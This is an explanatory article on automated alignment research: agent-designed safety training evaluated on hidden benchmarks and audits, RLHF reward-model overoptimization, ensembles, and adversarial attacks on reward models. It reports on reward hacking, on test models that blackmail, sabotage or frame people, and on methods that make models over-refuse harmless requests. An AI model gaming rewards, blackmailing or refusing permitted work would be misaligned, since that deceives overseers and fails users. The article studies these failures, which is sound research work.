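| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, in new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, from a benchmark used in the search | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a collection used in the search | 4.7× |
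| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who push back over several turns | 2× |

In all ten cases, the method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, though some benchmarks were harder to pass than others. The power-seeking benchmark used more games from the same collection, so it mainly checked for a sampling gap. The prompt-injection benchmark switched to an agent with software tools, so it was a better check for a coverage gap.

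The gains also persisted on the larger models, although none had more than about 14 billion parameters. The comparison slightly favors the methods, because for each failure the researchers picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark, then used the same benchmark to test the larger model.

### What the audits added

The cleanest test was Petri, because the researchers didn't use it to choose methods in these ten searches. Petri is an auditing tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behavior in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, held conversations of one, three or five turns with the trained model, and rated the worst behavior in each from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained model for nearly every failure and conversation length.

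The size of the improvement varied a good deal between failures. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the best possible rating. For deception it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although the benchmark gains for the two failures were almost the same. Ratings for different failures may not be on quite the same scale, but benchmark gains evidently predicted the size of the improvement in audits poorly.

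Chen and colleagues also audited some lower-ranked methods for these two failures. On deception, a mid-ranked method did as well as the winner. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. They audited only four methods per failure, so it is unclear whether the gains level off. If they do, the later part of the search mostly fitted methods to the benchmarks, which would be a weak and harmless Goodhart effect.

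### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

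However, the people couldn't run or revise their ideas, while the agents received a score after every attempt and tried about 150 methods per failure. The geometric mean widens this gap, because an idea that improves three benchmarks but slightly lowers a fourth scores zero, and someone who never sees a result can't correct that. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability.

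Anthropic illustrates the comparison with deception, where the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs and six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' methods were the winners of long searches, while the human proposals were untested first drafts. The best agent method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and that lead is partly luck, because the agents' figure is the highest of many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison. The study is good evidence that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour for running the model, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

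### Why the second study's methods transferred better

The two studies used different standards of success. In August, a method passed the hidden test if it beat the untrained model by any margin. By a similar standard, the best spring method would also have passed both of its transfer tests, since its PGR was well above zero on mathematics and coding. The spring tests also differed more from the search conditions, because they used different subjects and then a commercial model, while the August tests looked at the same failure as the search.

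The August study did include a trial on a model close to production. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours its best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts, scored with the Petri audits that guided the search, so it doesn't show transfer the way a successful production trial in the spring would have.

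The best evidence that varied tests matter comes from an experiment in the August study. Chen and colleagues had a team work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, where the negative figure means the model got worse. They then gave three more teams one jailbreak benchmark each. All of them made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on tests they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero.

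The limits on general ability still applied to the jailbreak teams, so those limits alone can't explain the transfer in the main study. The main search on jailbreaks used two of the same three benchmarks together, and its winning method also improved results on the third. The four single-benchmark teams are a small sample, but their results agree and support the removal view for different tests of the same failure. The experiment doesn't show whether tests for one failure would help with another. Chen and colleagues add that how well a method transfers depends on which benchmark the agents use and is hard to predict.

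The constraints dealt with a different problem, which is that a model can score well on many safety tests by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In another experiment, 12 agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, using Petri to score ten kinds of misbehavior. The highest-scoring method got 48 on a combined scale of 0 to 100, while the best method that passed every check got 22. The first also did better on nine of the ten kinds, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 had this fault.

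A separate check closed this measurement gap, but the researchers had to think of that check beforehand, and the best accepted method then only just passed. The checks on general ability in the ten main searches had a similar gap. The winning methods made the model worse at following instructions in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the same paper, therefore describes the methods as "largely preserving" general ability.

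The choice of problems probably helped too. Other researchers had already studied all ten failures, and the agents began by reading a survey of earlier methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used a published technique. Familiar methods may account for some of the transfer, as they may have in Goldie and colleagues' comparison. Neither study separates this effect from the effect of varied tests, and Chen and colleagues didn't run the same search on a problem without an established literature.

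Agents may do worse on such problems. The French news article *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, published by Clubic, cites Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, whose team found that agents doing open-ended research gave up promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. The finding is tentative because the team evaluated only two papers written by agents.

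### Who chose the tests

People made most of the choices that defined success in the August study. They picked the ten failures, the benchmarks for the search, the hidden benchmarks and the auditing tool. They also picked the model for each failure, choosing the one with the most room to improve. That choice makes sense for a study of whether agents can fix failures, but the gains may be larger than they would be for a typical model.

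The audits tested new scenarios but kept the benchmarks' idea of failure, because the auditor was instructed to provoke the same behavior that the benchmarks measured. If a benchmark defined deception too narrowly, the audit would probably miss the same kinds of deception. The auditor was also a Claude model, like the agents that designed the training methods, so they may share some errors of judgment.

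*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a more general criticism. It was published between the two studies and cites the spring one as an example of agents optimizing alignment metrics. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has to use proxies, because nobody can safely release a dangerous AI system to see whether it misbehaves. People therefore still have to judge whether agents are Goodharting the metrics (the measurement gap) and whether the experiments are representative (the coverage gap), and Bowkis and colleagues think people are often bad at such judgments.

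They also warn against treating related evidence as independent. The hidden benchmarks, the audits and the tests on larger models all used the same definitions of the ten failures, so an error in a definition could affect all three. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three tests designed by separate teams.

Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer to automate because tests chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. In one version of the paper, they call these tests "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". In the other, they say only that the tests are "pre-specified", which is more accurate, since fallible humans specified them. Still, the criticism is weaker here because people can check whether a small model still gives in to jailbreaks by trying some. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about systems that would be far more capable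 than people.

Anthropic itself lists several limits of the study. The ten failures are narrow compared with those that matter in commercial models, and they don't include political bias, for example. Some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them, so the agents have nothing to optimize. The accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them even if every test in the study was sound.

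## Reward models in language-model training

The searches described so far kept an objective if learners trained on it did well. Chatbot developers usually get their objective more directly. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the chatbot's language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

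A reward model is a learned objective without most of the outer loop used in meta-training. Developers train it to match recorded choices, but that training doesn't measure how a language model behaves after being optimized against it. Flaws that appear only during that optimization remain unless the developers collect more data and retrain the reward model.

### From preferences to scores

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ with probability

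$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y^{-})-r(x,y^{+})\big)}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The simplest way to use the result is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, now called the policy π, to maximize

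$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

D_KL measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Picking the best of 100 answers moves them by at most 3.6 nats, the unit of this measure. Reinforcement learning can move them much further, and went past 200 nats in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). The penalty keeps the policy close to π₀, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and it discourages real improvements too.

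### Where the analogy with environments breaks down

Prompts, responses and annotators together serve as the meta-distribution. Too few comparisons leave a sampling gap, and a dataset without medical questions leaves a coverage gap. If annotators prefer confident answers even when those are wrong, they create a measurement gap that more comparisons from similar annotators won't close.

The analogy does not hold for the responses. A maze stays the same while an agent learns to solve it, but the policy generates the responses that a reward model scores, and training changes the policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. Developers could therefore start with excellent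 coverage and lose it during training, even if the prompts and what users want stay the same.

A second difference is that developers often judge a reward model by a single learner, the policy they trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze rewards learned this way and used them to train new agents from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how much practice the original agent got while they collected comparisons of its behavior. With more practice, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward performed worse.

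This is probably because a well-practiced agent mostly runs well, so the comparisons used to learn the reward contained little information about how a beginner should improve. Oh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their update rule by regularly replacing experienced agents with new ones.

McKinney and colleagues found that averaging several reward models remedied the problem in a much simpler environment, where the agent should stay inside one of two rooms. With a single reward model, some new agents earned almost nothing. When they averaged five, every new agent did at least as well as the original one.

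### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

The closest counterpart here to a varied set of environments is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. An answer that exploits a mistake in one model should score badly with the others. This works less well the more the models' mistakes overlap.

Suppose each of k reward models gives an answer's true quality plus an error, with error variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. One can split each error into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by k and leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the averaged error is

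$$v=\rho\sigma^{2}+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^{2}}{k}.$$

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the variance v of the ensemble's average error is 0.52 for five models and 0.40 for infinitely many. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers whose quality follows a bell curve with variance 1, independent of the errors. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51, so the answer the ensemble scores highest has an average true quality of 2.51/√(1 + v). Its score overstates its quality by an average of v times that amount.

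| Reward models averaged | Error variance | True quality of the chosen answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five, correlation 0.4 | 0.52 | 2.03 | 1.06 |
| Infinitely many, correlation 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.12 | 0.85 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.20 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| A perfect judge | 0 | 2.51 | 0 |

Five models get about three quarters of the improvement that infinitely many would bring. Five models with independent errors do better than any number of models whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, so making the models different helps more than adding similar ones.

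This calculation describes only regressional Goodhart, and it can overstate the benefit of further search. In it, more optimization always helps, although less and less. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the single model's choice would have a true quality of 2.72. The errors of real reward models grow as the answers become more unusual, so true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

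### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on real preference data at Google. Language models have changed a lot since then, but the experiment is still useful because it separated the variety that comes from pretraining on general text from the variety that comes from fine-tuning on preferences. At each of three model sizes, up to three billion parameters, the researchers pretrained five copies with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

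The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. The largest ones predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across models. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. A developer therefore can't tell from a standard accuracy test which of these models will be safer to optimize against.

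The researchers then used the models to pick summaries and had a larger reward model compare the picks with ordinary outputs. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons. An ensemble of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds won 87.3%, and an ensemble whose models differed in pretraining won 90%. The pretraining ensemble lost about a third fewer comparisons than the single model, and the fine-tuning ensemble about a seventh fewer. Changing only the fine-tuning seed adds less variety because the models share the associations they learned in pretraining.

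The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the errors it was supposed to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. PaLM 2's ratings also favored ensembles, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse.

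Some exploits remained with every ensemble. An assistant trained to be helpful came to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference far beyond the data. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which contain less that could be wrong.

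Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so averaging could not cancel them out. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction once responses leave the range of the training data. The models were trained with different seeds but shared the same preferences, annotators and architecture. A more varied ensemble might have caught some of these habits, though probably not those that came from a real tendency in the annotators.

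Newer methods aim to provide variety with less computation. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, train one reward model with eight internal "experts" in each modified layer, then merge the experts so that the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one. In a test with small models, the best versions generally led to higher scores from a larger judge than ensembles of four reward models did, but the scores still fell after peaking. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could miss errors that come from the data.

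### What disagreement cannot reveal

If the members of an ensemble disagree about an answer, a developer might discard it or send it to a person. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why this check misses the errors that averaging leaves behind. In their analysis, disagreement measures only the private parts of the errors. If the models are calibrated to a common scale, its expected size is

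$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^{2}\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho).$$

For five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, the disagreement is 0.48 and the averaged error is 0.52. At a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08 and the averaged error rises to 0.92. The second ensemble would be far easier to exploit, even though its low disagreement would make it look far more trustworthy.

Reward models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives an answer a score of 8. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every model may overrate it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is too. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality or some further assumption.

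They also derive limits on the damage. Suppose the errors of the candidate answers have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v. If the ensemble picks the best of K answers, its score overstates the true quality on average by at most

$$\bar b+\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where b̄ is a constant error that applies equally to all answers to the prompt. On average, the chosen answer falls short of the best one available by at most 2√(2v log K). The constant disappears from this second limit because it can't affect which answer wins.

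These limits grow slowly with more search. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises them by only 41%, apart from the constant. They are also loose. For the five-model ensemble in the table, the formula allows an average shortfall of 4.38, while the actual shortfall is 0.47. The condition on the tails is a bigger concern. A reward model that makes small errors on ordinary answers and a huge one on a rare kind of gibberish may violate it badly, and measuring the variance on ordinary answers wouldn't reveal the violation.

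The guarantee also covers a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next candidates, provided the errors stay equally well behaved given the results so far. Afrin and Shihab say that this condition can fail when the policy and its evaluators change together. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance about a long run of reinforcement learning, where the policy is likely to find answers for which the condition fails.

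In experiments with real reward models, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Panels of up to five models were also used to choose among 32 attempted solutions to each school math problem, written by a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time. Choosing by the average score of all five models gave a correct solution for 10% of the test problems, compared with about 37% for a perfect judge. Panels of five did better than single models by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

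An outside measure is harder to find for tasks other than mathematics. Many researchers use a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth, but that model's random errors then look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab can remove this distortion with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. But when they compared two judges from different model families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The judges therefore tended to disagree on the prompts for which developers most need reward models.

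The researchers also devised a certificate that turns measurements into a guaranteed limit on the error. On the one real task where they could apply it, the limit was correct but useless, because with 80 pairs of answers the allowance for uncertainty was 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. They calculate that a useful certificate would need around 100,000 pairs.

### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

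A reward model can also train on its own mistakes, as in an adversarial curriculum. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly at NVIDIA trained a separate language model to find answers that one reward model overrates. The attacker's reward was

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\qquad\text{if }R_1(x,y)>T(x),$$

and much lower otherwise. R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and T(x) is the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker mainly looked for answers that the second model considered terrible and the first considered better than average.

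The attacks worked on three of the best reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than the alternative in 100% of cases for one model and in 83% and 79% for the other two. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so an ensemble can cancel errors like these.

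Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its preference data and retraining it from scratch. Each pair had an ordinary answer labeled as preferred and an adversarial one labeled as rejected. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one.

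The repaired model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.3% for the conventional one. As with Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models, scores on ordinary comparisons hardly reflected a difference that mattered a great deal under optimization. In the simulated experiments, the extra robustness raised the policy's peak quality only slightly, and its main benefit was that training could continue longer without harm.

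Performance was highest with about 1,000 added adversarial examples and fell with more, which the researchers attribute to the examples being too similar to one another. This resembles MetaGenRL's poor results on Lunar Lander after its designers added two more walking robots. The method tripled GPU time, from 224 to 672 hours.

Its main weakness is that it uses the second reward model as a proxy for an answer's true quality, just as GROOVE used A2C's score as a proxy for the best achievable score. If both reward models overrate long answers, the attacker is not rewarded for writing them, and the exploit never enters the training data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The method also automatically labels an unusual answer as bad when the reward models disagree about it, so it may teach a reward model to reject good but unfamiliar answers.

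In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) at first keep the reward model fixed while one model searches for its weaknesses and another learns to recognize exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others, which suggests that different exploits leave similar traces and that training does not have to include every exploit. Exploitative behavior also transferred between domains, as a model trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for sycophancy.

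### New preferences for a changing policy

When a policy's outputs change during training, the most direct response is to collect new preferences on its current outputs. Developers commonly repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of this cycle with small models. A larger reward model, with seven billion parameters, replaced the human annotators, and its scores defined true quality.

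After one round of preferences, further optimization eventually pushed true quality below zero, worse than the starting model. With new preferences in each round, true quality stayed positive even far from the starting point, including when the reward model trained only on the latest batch, which was no larger than the first. The improvement therefore came at least partly from having the right data, not just more of it. This supports the removal view, provided someone keeps updating the training distribution.

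The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. McKinney and colleagues' experiment suggests this is because a restarted policy passes through ordinary answers before it reaches unusual ones, and only the pooled data covers both. The pooled data was also larger, which helps by itself. Policies that continued from the previous round sometimes could not recover from exploits they had already learned, even with a better reward model.

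The gains leveled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. The simulated annotator was also right by definition, so the experiment had no gap between the annotator's preferences and the true objective. Human annotators might prefer the policy's new exploits, and each round of retraining would then reinforce the reward model's error.

Two recent systems update the reward during training instead of between rounds. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a reward model for video generation on the generator's current samples, on the grounds that optimization creates regions where the reward model had no supervision. *EvoRS* (2026) changes its reward system in response to failures in the policy's outputs. In an audit on writing tasks, signs of reward hacking increased with fixed rewards and with a method that updates its scoring criteria, but were less common with EvoRS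 and became rarer after it revised the rewards. The researchers hid the audit's categories from the part of the system that designs the rewards, so it could not optimize for the audit.

Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator trained together can develop shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. For example, if the evaluator's new training labels come from a model biased toward long answers, the system will find no failures to correct in a policy that writes long answers. Fresh responses can close a coverage gap, but the judge labeling them must still recognize their flaws.

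### Reward shaping across 64 tasks

Reward models rarely involve meta-learning in the sense used for update rules. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) introduces one recent attempt, MeRLa. It adds a correction Φ, learned from 64 auxiliary tasks, to the output of an ordinary reward model, and the sum guides reinforcement learning.

Chu describes this as two nested loops, with RLHF on individual tasks as the inner loop. But no policy trains during the meta-learning phase of the published procedure. The correction learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with extra terms that spread the scores out and keep the correction close to a particular mathematical form. The 64 tasks therefore make the preference data more varied, but they don't select against a correction that policies can exploit.

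An eight-billion-parameter model trained with MeRLa had a win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 84.3% for the same training without it. Results improved with the number of tasks and leveled off at around 64. Removing the component that chose which tasks to practice lowered performance by about 5.5 points, more than removing any part of the training objective. This is some evidence for both views, since variety helped and the choice of tasks mattered a lot.

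Chu also reports that the trained policies don't exhibit reward hacking. The evidence is that their responses used 23% more varied word sequences and that GPT-4 rated them higher on every dimension, including honesty and safety. Neither measure would reliably detect an exploit, because a policy can pad its answers with varied words, and GPT-4 may give high ratings to the same superficial features as the reward model does. AlpacaEval has the same limitation because it also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge.

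Other results don't depend on a judge's preferences. Accuracy on competition math problems rose from 44.5% to 53.4%, and compliance with instructions that a program can check rose from 74.8% to 81.2%. MeRLa may well be a useful training method, but success on these tasks is easy to verify, and reward hacking is mostly a concern when success is hard to verify. A better test for reward hacking would continue training well past the point of best performance and compare the reward with human judgments or a separate measure of quality, as Wolf and colleagues did with their simulated annotator.

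The paper also offers a theoretical safeguard, which is that the correction doesn't change which policy is best. It is supposed to have the form

$$\Phi(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big[\gamma\,\varphi(x,y_{\le t})-\varphi(x,y_{<t})\big],$$

where φ rates an unfinished response after each token (a word or part of a word). If γ is 1, the intermediate ratings cancel, and only the rating of the finished response minus the rating of the bare prompt remains. Chu's proof treats this remainder as independent of the policy. But the policy writes the finished response, so the remainder can change which response is best. It can't do so if φ is fixed at zero for all finished responses, but then Φ is the same for every response to a prompt and can't help to compare them.

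Even if the safeguard worked, it would not prevent reward hacking. Suppose the original reward model gives its highest score to a flattering but empty answer. If a correction preserves the best policy, that policy will still give the flattering answer. A correction that changes the best policy may remove the exploit or add a new one, and only an outside measure of quality could show which.

### Training on test scenarios or on principles

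*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of safety training, compares training data that resembles a test with data that doesn't. The study is relevant to the choice of a training distribution, but it isn't evidence about reward models because the data is used to train the language model itself.

Earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests where an AI could protect itself or advance a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across these tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on the responses where the AI behaved well. They then improved the responses by including reasoning about ethics, and finally tried a different kind of data, in which users face an ethical dilemma and the AI advises them.

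| Added training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. It also transferred better. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on held-out automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on test-like scenarios is risky because it makes the test less able to detect a remaining problem.

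The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios and almost never committed blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

The researchers credit the advice data's success to teaching the principles behind good behavior, and their results partly support this. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data, so an unfamiliar kind of scenario was not enough by itself. The test-like scenarios didn't go through the same rewriting, so better-written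 responses may explain some of the difference in transfer.

Material even less like the tests also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added to ordinary chat training more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. They left the users' requests unchanged, but scores on the tests improved faster, by a small but significant margin.

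The researchers also used a reward model, the preference model from Anthropic's own RLHF, to choose which responses to train on. This worked even worse than keeping the responses with good behavior. They think the preference model of the time was poorly calibrated for such situations. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training environments that encourage it.
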